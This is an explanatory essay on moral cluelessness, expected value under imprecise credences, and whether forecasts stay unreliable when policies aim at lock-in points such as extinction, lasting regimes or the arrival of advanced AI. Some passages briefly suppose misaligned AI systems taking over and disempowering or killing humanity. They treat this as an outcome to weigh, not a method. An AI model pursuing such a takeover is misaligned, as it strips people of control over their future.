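# Do Forecasts of Long-Run Consequences Stay Unreliable When Policies Target Lock-In?

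## What makes the long-run effects of an action hard to forecast?

People can often tell which of two actions will turn out better over a week or a year, as a doctor can when deciding whether to set a broken leg. But an action goes on having effects long afterward, and the unforeseen effects may well outweigh the foreseen ones. Moral philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for having no justified view on which of two actions is better when all consequences are counted. They have argued for more than a century over whether the problem of unforeseen effects undermines ordinary judgments about what to do. The dispute now matters most for plans to improve the far future.

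The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a vaccination campaign has a 90% chance of saving 100 lives and a 10% chance of causing 50 deaths. Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50, or 85 lives saved. If 50 people die, the campaign's actual consequences are bad, but approving it was still a good decision given the evidence at the time.

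Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future ought to weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. The case for it starts from how large the future could be. Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) that even if humanity never leaves Earth, it could survive for about 500 million years before the Sun makes the planet too hot for complex life. Settling other star systems would make that future many times larger. Tarsney takes the "ought" in longtermism as relative to evidence, meaning that it concerns the effects a person can reasonably expect, given what she knows and how well she can reason from it. The view therefore depends on forecasts, because the size of the far future gives no reason to prefer one present action over another if nobody can tell which actions make that future better.

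### Ripples on a pond

This worry is much older than longtermism. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) observed that no one who weighs effects rationally would rely on a forecast that went beyond "a few centuries at most", and that people usually think it enough to secure a balance of good within years, months or days. Yet our choice of action may change the universe for all time. Moore argued that to call one action even probably better than another, we must assume that the effects we can't forecast will not generally reverse the balance of good among those we can. He tentatively suggested that they will not, because events depend more and more over time on circumstances that are the same whichever action we took, until all that remains of the action is "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". He did not claim to have proved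 this, and he thought that without a proof we have no rational ground for calling any action even probably right.

In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, J. J. C. Smart (1973) assumed that the remote consequences of most actions approach zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond", though he said he did not know how to prove it. He made an exception for "all or nothing" situations, including that of a person able to end human life altogether. Adam and Eve were his counterexample to fading, because if they stay childless there is no human race, and that difference does not shrink with the generations. Two ordinary parents can worry less, because ecological forces will presumably determine the size of the future population, and if these parents have no remote descendants, other people will have more. People who hope to steer the far future are in effect looking for more situations like Smart's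 exception.

Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the ripples picture fails even for trivial acts, such as stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of that day, both of them reach each place at a slightly different time than they otherwise would have, so they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds, and those people affect others in turn. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is overwhelmingly likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and hence which child the couple has. The effects of the help then include everything this child does that the other would not have done, and everything that follows from it. The difference in value between the two lives is very unlikely to be smaller than the value of the help itself, and the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation.

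James Lenman had already drawn a severe conclusion from this mechanism in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, quotes his central story. In what is now southern Germany, a hundred years before the birth of Jesus, a bandit named Richard spares a pregnant woman named Angie on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's mercy eventually leads to Hitler's millions of victims. The story is less contrived than it sounds, because a family tree has 2^100 places a hundred generations back, vastly more than the number of people then alive, so the same people fill many places each. Shiller notes that most people of Angie's time who had any twentieth-century descendants could count Hitler among them.

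Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) summarizes his argument as follows. We can foresee only a tiny fraction of an act's actual consequences, so if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether an important act is right. We could not even tell whether Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust. But we can tell that he was, so consequentialism is false. Abandoning consequentialism does not remove the difficulty, though. As Smart and Greaves both say, it affects any moral theory that gives good consequences some weight, which is nearly all of them.

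Shiller thinks that an act's long-run effects may fade if the fundamental laws of nature leave many events to chance. Each act would then leave open an enormous set of futures, and the sets left open by two routine acts would resemble each other as two large random samples from one population do. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack does not change the odds of drawing any particular card after a fair shuffle. Similarly, Richard's mercy may have raised the chance that Hitler would be born without raising the chance that somebody like him would be. The argument covers only routine acts, and it does not apply if determinism is true.

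### Effects that cancel and effects that do not

If the unforeseen effects stay large, the good and bad ones usually won't balance in the actual outcome. When many independent gains and losses of equal size add up, the total's average distance from zero grows with the square root of their number. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will have better actual consequences than another.

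However, the balancing often holds as a claim about expected value. Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, illustrates this with an example in which a dictator lets a visitor decide whether a prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. The fate of another prisoner, Jones, depends on that choice and on a coin toss whose result the visitor never learns. If the coin lands heads, Jones shares Smith's fate, and if it lands tails, he meets the opposite one. Choosing life for Smith saves 1.5 people in expectation, and choosing death saves 0.5. With a third prisoner and a second coin, the figures are 2 and 1, but there is a one in four chance that sparing Smith costs a life overall. Norcross then raises the number of other prisoners to seven million. If each has his own coin, the outcomes of the two choices will differ by about 2,100 lives on average, and the chance that sparing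 Smith turns out better is about 50.015%. The expected difference is still exactly one life, and the visitor should still spare Smith.

We can imagine countless ways that helping an old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but for each there is an equally plausible way that walking past her could do the same. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The unforeseeable effects are equally likely to follow from either action, so they cancel out in expectation and the choice depends on the foreseeable ones.

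Lenman had anticipated this answer, which relies on a principle of indifference. The principle tells us to give possibilities equal probability when our evidence favours none of them, and it gives contradictory results if we apply it without restriction. If someone draws a book from a shelf you have never seen, the probability of a red cover is one half when you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth when you divide them into ten colours. Greaves grants that nobody knows how to state the right restriction in general. But statisticians use something like the principle whenever they start from a "flat" assumption about an unknown quantity, and the paired stories about the old lady match so exactly that it is hard not to give them equal probabilities.

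Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that helping the old lady does change some probabilities, such as that of befriending her or meeting her children, so exact equality is too strict a test. He suggests it is enough that we have no reason to think the unforeseeable consequences of either act would tend to be substantially better. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, also finds Lenman too pessimistic, arguing on statistical grounds that we have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences.

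Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises, on Greaves's account, when three conditions hold of a pair of actions, A1 and A2:

- **CC1:** we have some reasons to think that A1's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than A2's;
- **CC2:** we have some reasons to think the opposite;
- **CC3:** it is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

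Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because the nets prevent malaria deaths among children under five, and the data on this are fairly solid. But each child saved adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years, and may go on to have children. Lower child mortality also changes how many children other parents choose to have, in ways that are hard to estimate. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good, and its effect on everyone else could be far larger than the benefit to the child. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that governments feel less pressure to provide health services when outsiders pay for them.

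Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct benefit of a donation for bednets is worth 1 unit and its effect through population is worth either +10 or −10. If the two are equally likely, they cancel, and the expected value is 1. If the bad outcome has a probability of 60%, the expected value is 1 + 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, or −1. The expected value turns negative once that probability passes 55%, or 50.5% if the population effects are 100 units instead of 10. In the case of the old lady, symmetry makes the good and bad outcomes equally likely. The bednet case lacks that symmetry because the arguments that the world is overpopulated differ from the arguments that it is underpopulated, and they rest on different evidence. No sensible principle requires us to be 50% confident of a claim just because the debate about it is unresolved.

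Philosophers disagree about how much this should trouble anyone. Greaves points out that choosing a degree course or deciding whether to give up caffeine can satisfy the same three conditions, yet few people feel paralysed by such choices. She leaves open whether the discomfort that donors feel has some other source. Lok Lam Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves allows.

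### Fading, noise and indeterminacy

People who call the far future unpredictable may have any of three claims in mind, and often they run them together.

They may mean that an action's expected effect fades towards zero over time, which some writers call wash-out. A new law's expected effect fades if later governments will probably repeal the law, or would probably have passed it anyway. This claim restates the ripples reply in terms of expected effects. The evidence about who is later born does not refute it, because two actual histories can differ hugely even when the expected difference is zero.

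Or they may mean that forecasts become noisy, so that the range of outcomes around the best estimate widens. Tarsney cites several reasons to expect this, including studies in which social, economic and technological forecasts become less accurate as the horizon lengthens, and the sensitivity of complex systems to tiny differences in starting conditions. Noise alone does not change expected value, as the case of the seven million prisoners shows. It becomes a problem when it is so bad that we cannot distinguish the actions that would improve the far future from those that would damage it. Then, on the version of the worry that Tarsney examines, no available action substantially improves the far future in expectation, which is the same result that fading produces.

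The remaining claim is that the expected value has no definite sign. The EA Forum's topic page on cluelessness gives the example of slightly faster economic growth, which might foster more patient and pro-social attitudes but might also increase carbon emissions and worsen the climate. On that account, we cannot say that promoting growth is better than, worse than or equal in expected value to leaving it alone. In the bednet sums, a donor who puts the bad outcome at 53% gets an expected value of +0.4, and one who puts it at 57% gets −0.4, so the sign is unsettled if the evidence does not support one figure over the other. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying Cluelessness*, reports that some people doubt whether cluelessness differs importantly from facing a wide spread of possible values, and argues that orthodox decision theory cannot handle it. Others model cluelessness with imprecise credences,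 which represent a belief state by a set of probability functions instead of one, or trace it to unawareness, our failure to conceive of some outcomes that matter.

A reply to one of these claims need not answer the others. Proof that a policy's effects would last a million years would show that they don't fade, but it wouldn't help a donor who cannot tell whether those effects are good, and a mistake would do more harm. More accurate population forecasts would reduce the noise in estimates of the bednets' effects, but might not settle whether a larger population is a good thing. Tarsney's models compare near-term and long-term projects when it is harder to make a predictable difference to the further future. They use precise probabilities from the start, so they cannot show that a definite sign exists.

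One proposed way around this difficulty is to target a lock-in point, a near event after which some important feature of the world is very unlikely to change for a very long time. The forecast then only has to extend to that event. The other is to limit how far ahead we consider, on the grounds that either uncertainty stops growing at some date or consequences after that date do not count in the decision.

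## Can an expected value have no definite sign?

When the evidence leaves open whether a donation for bednets does more good than harm in the long run, the natural thing to say is that the donor doesn't know its expected value. Some philosophers go further. They hold that there may be no single expected value for her to know, and so no fact about whether it is positive or negative. The argument, applied to two acts A and B, has four premises:

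1. Evidence about far effects does not fix one probability function, meaning one complete assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes.
2. Choosing one of the functions that the evidence allows would be arbitrary.
3. On some of those functions A has the higher expected value, and on others B does.
4. One act is better in expectation than another only if it comes out ahead on every function that the evidence allows.

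So neither act is better in expectation. They aren't equal either, since equal acts would have the same expected value under every function.

### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

A case that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 illustrates imprecise credences. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the evidence allows any probability from 0 to 2/3 for black. A person with imprecise credences has this whole range as her credence in black, and a set of probability functions represents her beliefs.

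Mogensen (2019) reports in *Maximal cluelessness* that many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, because yellow adds equally to both options.

Orthodox Bayesians believe that a rational person has one precise probability for every proposition and chooses the act with the highest expected value. They can answer that nothing in the description of the urn favours black over yellow, so each should get 1/3, and people who bet in the popular way are mistaken. The far effects of a donation for bednets have no such symmetry. Mogensen calls the view that we can maximise expected value here as usual "the Naïve Response". He thinks that if we gave a precise probability to every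 effect on population, politics and growth, we would be claiming far more knowledge than we have.

But a person with many probability functions cannot simply maximise expected value, because each function gives her a different figure. She needs another rule, and Mogensen discusses the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set. For a choice between two acts, this amounts to the unanimity requirement in the argument above.

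One rival to maximality judges each act by its lowest expected value on any function in the set, which Mogensen thinks is too pessimistic to be a requirement of reason. Another, the liberal rule, permits only acts that are best on at least one function. It can differ from maximality when there are three or more options. Suppose act A is worth 10 on one function and 0 on the other, act B is worth 0 and 10, and act C is worth 4 on both. Maximality permits C because neither A nor B beats it on both functions, but the liberal rule forbids C because it is never the best. Mogensen claims only that maximality is plausible enough that we can't rule it out, so we should not rely on conclusions that conflict with it.

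### A worked example

Suppose that an act brings a sure benefit of 1 unit and also causes either a gain or a loss of 1,000,000 units in the far future. If *p* is the probability of the gain, the expected value is

1 + 1,000,000*p* − 1,000,000(1 − *p*) = 1 + 1,000,000(2*p* − 1).

If the evidence allows any *p* from 0.4 to 0.6, the act's expected value runs from −199,999 to +200,001. Doing nothing is worth 0 on every probability function, so it is better than the act on some and worse on others, and maximality permits both. Adding a further sure benefit of 100 changes the range to −199,899 to +200,101, and maximality still permits both. The total sure benefit would have to reach 200,000 before the act was at least as good as doing nothing on every function.

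Someone who is indifferent between two options regards them as exactly equal, so any improvement to one settles the choice, whereas a small improvement may not settle a choice between incomparable options. If the evidence fixed *p* at 0.4999995, the expected value of the original act would be exactly zero, and an extra 100 would be a decisive reason to go ahead. But when *p* ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, an extra 100 does not settle the choice.

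The extra 100 still makes the improved act better than the original at every value of *p*, so maximality forbids the original whenever the improved act is also available. Yet neither act is better than, worse than, or equal to doing nothing. This would be impossible if, for any two options, one had to be better or the two had to be exactly equal.

The higher the stakes, the less imprecision it takes to leave an expected value without a definite sign. If *p* ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the original act is definitely worth doing when the far gain or loss is less than 5 units. With a million units at stake, even a range from 0.4999 to 0.5001 gives expected values from −199 to +201. Someone who believes that the far future dominates the value of our acts therefore has to have extremely precise probabilities for far effects or accept that the expected value often has no definite sign.

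### Bednets or a day as Batman's sidekick

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. In 2013, one wish let Miles Scott, a boy who had been treated for leukaemia, help a man dressed as Batman fight villains in San Francisco. The average wish costs about $7,500. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity needs between $757 and $3,197 to do as much good as preventing the death of a child under five. By that estimate, the malaria charity could use the price of one wish to do as much good as preventing between two and ten such deaths. The philosopher Peter Singer concluded that donors who want to do the most good should not fund wishes.

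Mogensen accepts the near-term figures but argues that they make up very little of the difference in expected value, because tiny changes in the chance of human extinction matter far more. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing this chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. On that estimate, a donation that saves one child does more harm than good if it also raises the risk of extinction by more than one in 10^16 (ten thousand trillion).

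Nobody knows whether bednets raise or lower the risk of extinction. Studies disagree on whether a fall in births fully offsets the lives saved. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions, and either could affect the risk. Mogensen thinks that a reasonable person's set of probability functions should therefore be wide enough to include at least one that ranks Make-A-Wish above the bednet charity. If so, maximality permits giving to either charity.

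Mogensen admits that he can't prove the set must be spread so widely, because there is no accepted theory of which functions a body of evidence allows. James Joyce found a counterexample to one proposal, that credences should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open. In his example, a coin of unknown bias is drawn at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. The evidence leaves every bias open, yet the right credence that the coin will land heads is exactly 1/2. Without a better theory, Mogensen's case rests on the intuition that the evidence is too ambiguous for anything narrower. He says he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities but doesn't know how to defend them without playing down our uncertainty.

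The result might also change if the donor has more charities to choose from. Suppose a function ranks bednets below wishes because it assigns a high probability to harmful population growth. The same function would presumably rank a good family planning charity above both. If every function ranks some charity above Make-A-Wish, the liberal rule forbids giving to Make-A-Wish, but maximality still permits it unless a single charity ranks above it on every function. Mogensen is not sure that there is such a charity for each function, since family planning programmes also have uncertain side effects. He also doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future would do better, because we have little evidence that they achieve their aims.

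### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Mogensen's argument is about effects he can name. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objects that he himself plays down our uncertainty by omitting matters we should be especially clueless about. In 2025, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni wrote a series of essays on unawareness that centred on what we have failed to imagine. He restated their argument in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (2026).

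Unawareness, in this sense, includes both outcomes we have not conceived of and the many we conceive of only in outline. "Misaligned AIs take over" describes a future in which AI systems with goals that conflict with ours gain control of the world, but it covers many possible worlds, some of which may be far worse than others. DiGiovanni distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty. A roulette player can list the possible outcomes and say exactly what each is worth to her; she just doesn't know which will happen. An impartial altruist, who gives equal weight to everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live, cares about details that her coarse descriptions of outcomes leave out, so those descriptions have no definite value for her until someone fills in the details.

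In the worked example, the expected value had no definite sign because the probability was imprecise. Unawareness can have the same result even when the probability is exact. Suppose an act raises the chance of some coarsely described outcome by exactly one percentage point. If it is equally reasonable to put the average value of the worlds covered by that description anywhere from −1,000,000 to +3,000,000, the expected value of this effect is between −10,000 and +30,000.

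DiGiovanni argues from three premises. The normative premise is that to justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences of both acts, would give the first act the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the act seems good by some rule of thumb. The conceptual premise is that if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting that result, the opposite result, or a tie. The empirical premise is that our understanding is that coarse for any pair of acts. He concludes that we are never justified in preferring one act to another by comparing their total consequences.

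This conclusion goes well beyond Mogensen's, which concerns a few charities. It does not imply that nothing matters, because we may still have reasons to be honest or compassionate that do not depend on total consequences. The argument doesn't need sets of probability functions, which are one way to model the missing comparison. Someone who distrusts that model could still accept all three premises.

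### Is a best guess always available?

Orthodox Bayesians reply that we can always come up with a number. Nate Soares points out that every decision is a kind of bet, including a decision to wait, and that we have to choose something. DiGiovanni agrees that we have to choose, but he thinks a forced choice doesn't show that impartial reasons favour the option we took, any more than picking one of two identical tins shows that we believe it is better. His objection is that we have no reason to choose one figure over many others, not merely that committing to a figure is uncomfortable.

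A better argument for precision is that people with imprecise credences can pass up a sure gain. Mogensen discusses an example from Adam Elga. Suppose a woman's credence in some proposition runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and she knows she is about to be offered two bets in quick succession. One pays $15 if the proposition is false and costs her $10 if it is true. The other reverses these payoffs. She would gain $5 by taking both, whether or not the proposition is true. But the expected value of each bet alone runs from −$5 to +$10, so maximality permits her to decline both.

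The worked example leads to a similar problem. Suppose someone is about to carry out the act with the extra 100. Maximality permits her to give it up for doing nothing, and then to give up doing nothing for the act without the extra 100. She ends up with an option that is 100 units worse on every probability function. Philosophers call such a series of swaps a money pump, and Gustafsson used one in 2022 to argue against incomparability.

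Defenders of imprecision have to say that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice is permissible on its own. A person who remembers what she gave up can then refuse the last swap. DiGiovanni rejects the principle behind the money pump, which is that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. He finds this principle much less plausible than his own normative premise. On his view, past offers can therefore affect what it is rational to do now. This is a real drawback in how the theory handles sequences of choices, but it does not help the donor decide which probability to use for the effects of bednets.

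Precise Bayesians also appeal to results. Carl Shulman rejects imprecise credences, arguing that coarser numbers lead to worse predictions and decisions. Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, makes a similar case from the record of geopolitical forecasters, whose quick guesses tend to do better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that this is circular, because any standard for "better decisions" across many problems already assumes a precise weighting of those problems. The charge seems too strong for resolved forecasting questions, where anyone can count how often the guesses were right. It has more force when someone extends the record to effects that nobody will ever observe, because that assumes questions about elections and questions about the next million years belong to the same class, which the evidence from elections does not settle.

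### Credences that further thought would change

Lewis agrees with Greaves and Mogensen that the bednet case contains a serious problem, and that it is too glib to write down some numbers and move on. But he thinks imprecise credences describe the problem badly. He objects that, under maximality, a single function in the set can block a comparison, however implausible it is next to the others. We usually have some sense of which functions are more reasonable. Someone unsure whether the chance of rain tomorrow is 5% or 70% may still find one figure more reasonable. Lewis would rather combine such impressions into a single distribution, even an imperfect one, than ignore them.

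He also points out that imprecise credences can fail to respond to evidence. Take a coin of unknown bias, and a set that includes every probability function with some estimate of heads between 0 and 1. After 100 tosses with 90 heads, a Bayesian who began by treating every bias as equally likely would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 91/102, or about 89%. But a function in the set that began as if it had already recorded a million tails would still put it below 0.01%. For any run of tosses, the set includes functions with priors so strong that the tosses barely change their estimates, so the range never shrinks. Lewis fears that, in the same way, a series of studies could show that saving children with bednets increases the population, and a few such functions would still leave the donor without an answer.

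Removing the stubborn functions would solve this, but someone has to decide which ones are too stubborn, and introspection is little help. Lewis says he can imagine versions of Mogensen's set in which a month of careful thought would settle the question in favour of bednets, and others in which centuries of work would not. In the worked example, if the lowest reasonable value of *p* is close to 0.5, the answer depends on whether the set includes values below 0.4999995, which no one can find out by introspection. Orthodox Bayesians have a milder version of the same difficulty, since different precise distributions can seem equally reasonable, but one eccentric estimate affects an average much less than it affects a requirement that all estimates agree.

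Lewis's own account replaces imprecision with fragility. A credence is fragile if further thought or evidence would probably change it, and resilient if it would not. For example, a credence of 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads is resilient. Much the same is true of our credence that helping an old lady across the road will lead to a better set of future people rather than a worse one. No amount of study would tell us which, so we can ignore that effect. But someone may be 50% confident today that economic growth is good for the far future and expect a month's work to change that credence. For Lewis, complex cluelessness is having fragile credences about considerations that largely determine whether an act is worth doing.

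In the worked example, suppose that *p* is precisely 0.5 now, and that an investigation will move it to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Acting now is worth 1 unit in expectation. Someone who investigates first can act if *p* rises, when acting is worth 200,001 units, and do nothing if it falls. That plan is worth about 100,000 units in expectation, so she should investigate unless the investigation is very expensive. If her credence would stay at 0.5 whatever she learned, the investigation would be worth nothing. Lewis thinks that effective altruists have put too much effort into measuring near-term results and too little into questions of this kind.

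This is useful advice for anyone who accepts the numbers. But the calculation needs a precise *p* and a precise forecast of how *p* will change, and the argument for indeterminacy challenges both. In DiGiovanni's view, when an expected value is missing, our evidence and principles of rationality don't determine one, so we wouldn't discover it by thinking longer.

Lewis maintains that even a weak guess is enough. If he had to choose between the two charities at gunpoint, he would not flip a coin, and he says that withholding judgment will do worse if his guesses are at all better than chance. DiGiovanni doubts that we know our guesses are better than chance, since whatever shapes our intuitions about total consequences may have little to do with the truth. If we knew that our guess about the sign was right 51% of the time, a guess that the far effect was good would make *p* equal to 0.51 and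 the expected value +20,001. DiGiovanni instead treats a hunch as one more piece of evidence to weigh. If it moves the range for *p* from 0.4–0.6 to 0.41–0.61, for instance, the expected value still runs from −179,999 to +220,001.

### Do the unknown effects cancel, or are they few?

William MacAskill and Soares have each suggested treating what we can't foresee as neutral. If we have no idea whether the unknown consequences are good or bad overall, the good and bad ones should cancel in expectation, as they do for the old lady. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction is different from having evidence that both directions are equally likely. Each new consideration we discover is evidence about the kind we had been missing, so we can no longer assume that the unknown consequences cancel. The considerations we notice are also a biased sample, because people tend to pursue hypotheses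 that interest them.

A commenter on DiGiovanni's post objected that if we know which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them, and then we aren't clueless. DiGiovanni replied that the information suggests corrections in several directions and that their net effect is ambiguous. This position is coherent, but it commits him to saying that our information about our biases is substantial enough to rule out a neutral estimate but too ambiguous to support any other.

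Greaves and MacAskill argue that unawareness is no worse than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases we lack information but can still make trade-offs. One way is to group everything we haven't thought of into a single "catch-all" outcome and give it a probability and a value. DiGiovanni objects that any precise value for the catch-all would be as arbitrary as the numbers it was meant to replace.

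Some practically minded critics doubt that the problem is so large. They argue that people often claim thousands of considerations point each way but seldom produce them, and that anyone who lists the serious candidates in reasonable detail may end up with a manageable number. This is a fair challenge to careless versions of the argument, and defenders of a policy can respond to it by writing the list and estimating each item. It is less effective against DiGiovanni's version, in which even a short list can contain items like "misaligned AIs take over", whose value depends on details that nobody has worked out. The people who write the list also can't tell how much is missing from it. Earlier generations overlooked considerations that later reversed their judgments, and DiGiovanni takes this as evidence that we are doing the same.

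### How coarse is too coarse?

Everyday decisions involve unawareness too. No one can list everything that might follow from taking a new job, yet people compare jobs all the time. Richard Ngo asks why the same limits should leave us clueless about the impartial good. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. A comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and he thinks most personal decisions don't reach this threshold because we understand them better and have a good record with them. The worked example gives this some support, since the same range of probabilities that leaves the sign open when a million units are at stake makes the act clearly worthwhile when the stakes are 4. But no one has a way to measure how coarse our understanding of a given policy is, so people who agree on the threshold can still disagree about which policies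 cross it.

If the argument is sound, it can make a practical difference to someone who cares about more than total consequences. Someone who also cares about keeping promises or relieving suffering close at hand may have given up some of that for an expected benefit to the far future. She has less reason to make that sacrifice if the benefit has no definite sign. Other readers think the argument makes no practical difference, because if it is sound, no option is better than any other and we lose nothing by doing what we would have done anyway. They would be right if only total consequences mattered.

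In 2026 the EA Forum held an essay competition for criticisms of the argument, followed by a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* to discuss them. One entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, points out that the normative premise refers to the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, and argues that we might be able to infer that verdict without estimating the consequences ourselves. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes difficult questions from those that no one could realistically answer, and argues that it is premature to put the long-run effects of our acts in the second group. DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't require these questions to be unanswerable, since it concerns what we are justified in preferring now. Still, if they are only difficult, there is a reason to keep working on them, and the sign may yet become clear for some acts.

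DiGiovanni says he is relatively confused about the normative premise and about the claim that we shouldn't always fall back on a best guess. He also says that disagreements over the empirical premise come down partly to intuitions that are hard to spell out. Critics have not shown how to choose a probability non-arbitrarily when the evidence conflicts. Defenders still need to show, in any particular case, that the reasonable probabilities are spread widely enough to leave the expected value without a definite sign. So anyone who claims that a policy is good for the far future in expectation has to show that it comes out ahead on every reasonable way of filling in the details, or explain why it can be better without doing so.

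## What is a lock-in point, and could advanced AI create one?

An attractor state is one that the world tends to stay in after entering it. Human extinction is one, and a world government too strong to overthrow might be another. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) call these "persistent states" in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, though an earlier version of the paper used "attractor states". Part of their case is that we can influence which of these states the world enters.

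Lock-in happens when some important feature of the world becomes fixed for a very long time. The lock-in point is the event or period that settles which lasting state the world enters. The most detailed account is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, published by the research organisation Forethought. They define a feature as locked in at some time if an imaginary observer would have notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. The observer is extremely well informed, as if she had watched millions of civilisations like ours, but she still treats the weather and the genes of future people as random.

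Toby Ord had instead described lock-in, in *The Precipice*, as a condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Suppose an immortal dictator could repeal any law tomorrow but will never want to. Whether his laws are "almost impossible to change" depends on whether we count his own power to repeal them, but an observer can predict that they will last. However, Finnveden and colleagues admit that the predictive definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes his first idea of a good society from people who have reflected for so long that they are unlikely to change their minds, though they remain willing to.

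William MacAskill prefers a weaker notion, which he calls persistent path-dependence. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he looks for effects that meet three conditions:

- they could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently;
- in expectation, they last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan;
- they predictably change the expected value of civilisation, even in the very distant future.

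One of his examples is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The winner's system of government might change many times, but the outcome could still meet all three conditions if the later course of history depended on who won, and if that gave us reason to expect it to go better or worse. MacAskill regards lock-in as a large amount of this path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two. People who think we are clueless will dispute his third condition.

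### Extinction and lasting regimes

Human extinction is the clearest case of lock-in, because an extinct species does not come back, whatever else happens. Survival is less stable, since humanity could get through one century and still die out in the next. A lasting world regime is the disputed case, because no government so far has survived for more than a tiny fraction of the time longtermists have in mind.

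MacAskill thinks preventing extinction is less special than it seems to people who consider it the only way to have a predictable effect on the far future, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50%. If all life died, or if no such species evolved, he thinks it about 50% likely that aliens would one day settle our part of space. If both figures are 50%, the chance that the region stays empty is only 25%, so preventing extinction mostly changes who lives there. Someone who expected the replacements to be as good as us would then value preventing extinction 75% less than if the region were certain to stay empty.

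A takeover by AI systems raises a similar issue, because systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who calls this a long-run loss is judging one lasting civilisation to be worse than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept that judgment while refusing to compare a future led by the United States with one led by China. But we could have much better evidence for one of these comparisons than for the other, even though they are of the same kind.

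Someone who thinks only extinction has lasting effects may make a different decision from someone who thinks regimes can have them too. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which governments can form a strong world government. Doing so would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century, but it would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If survival without the new government is worth 100 units, refusing to form it is worth 99 in expectation, and forming it is worth 95. A planner who thought only extinction had lasting effects would form it to gain 1 unit, but would lose 5 because society would be worse.

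### The lock-in argument

The argument that aiming at a lock-in point makes long-run effects predictable has four premises:

- **Arrival:** a lock-in point is near enough for us to forecast.
- **Persistence:** what it settles will last.
- **Steering:** a policy we could adopt now shifts the odds between the possible outcomes in a known direction.
- **Ranking:** we know which of those outcomes is better.

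If all four are true, we can predict that the policy improves the far future without foreseeing the events in between. We can ask how it would affect a near event, such as the terms on which countries first share control of advanced AI. That is easier than asking how it would affect life in a million years. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists other possible lock-in points, including the creation of a permanent world government, decisions about the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources in space.

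The claim that an outcome will persist is still a claim about the far future, but it requires only that nothing will undo the outcome. We can sometimes know this even when we could not have predicted the details of what happened. For example, we can be confident that the stones in a rockslide will not roll back up the hill without knowing where each one will land.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a lock-in point arrives this century and a 10% chance that its result then lasts a million years instead of soon fading. A policy raises the chance of the better outcome from 50% to 51%, and that outcome is worth 1 unit a year more than the worse one. The policy's expected long-run benefit is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 200 units. Halving the chance of arrival or of persistence reduces the benefit to 100 units. If the policy instead lowers the chance of the better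 outcome to 49%, or if we have mistaken the worse outcome for the better one, the expected effect is −200 units. As long as both outcomes are equally likely to last, the chances of arrival and persistence change the size of the expected effect but not its sign, which depends on whether the policy favors the outcome that is actually better.

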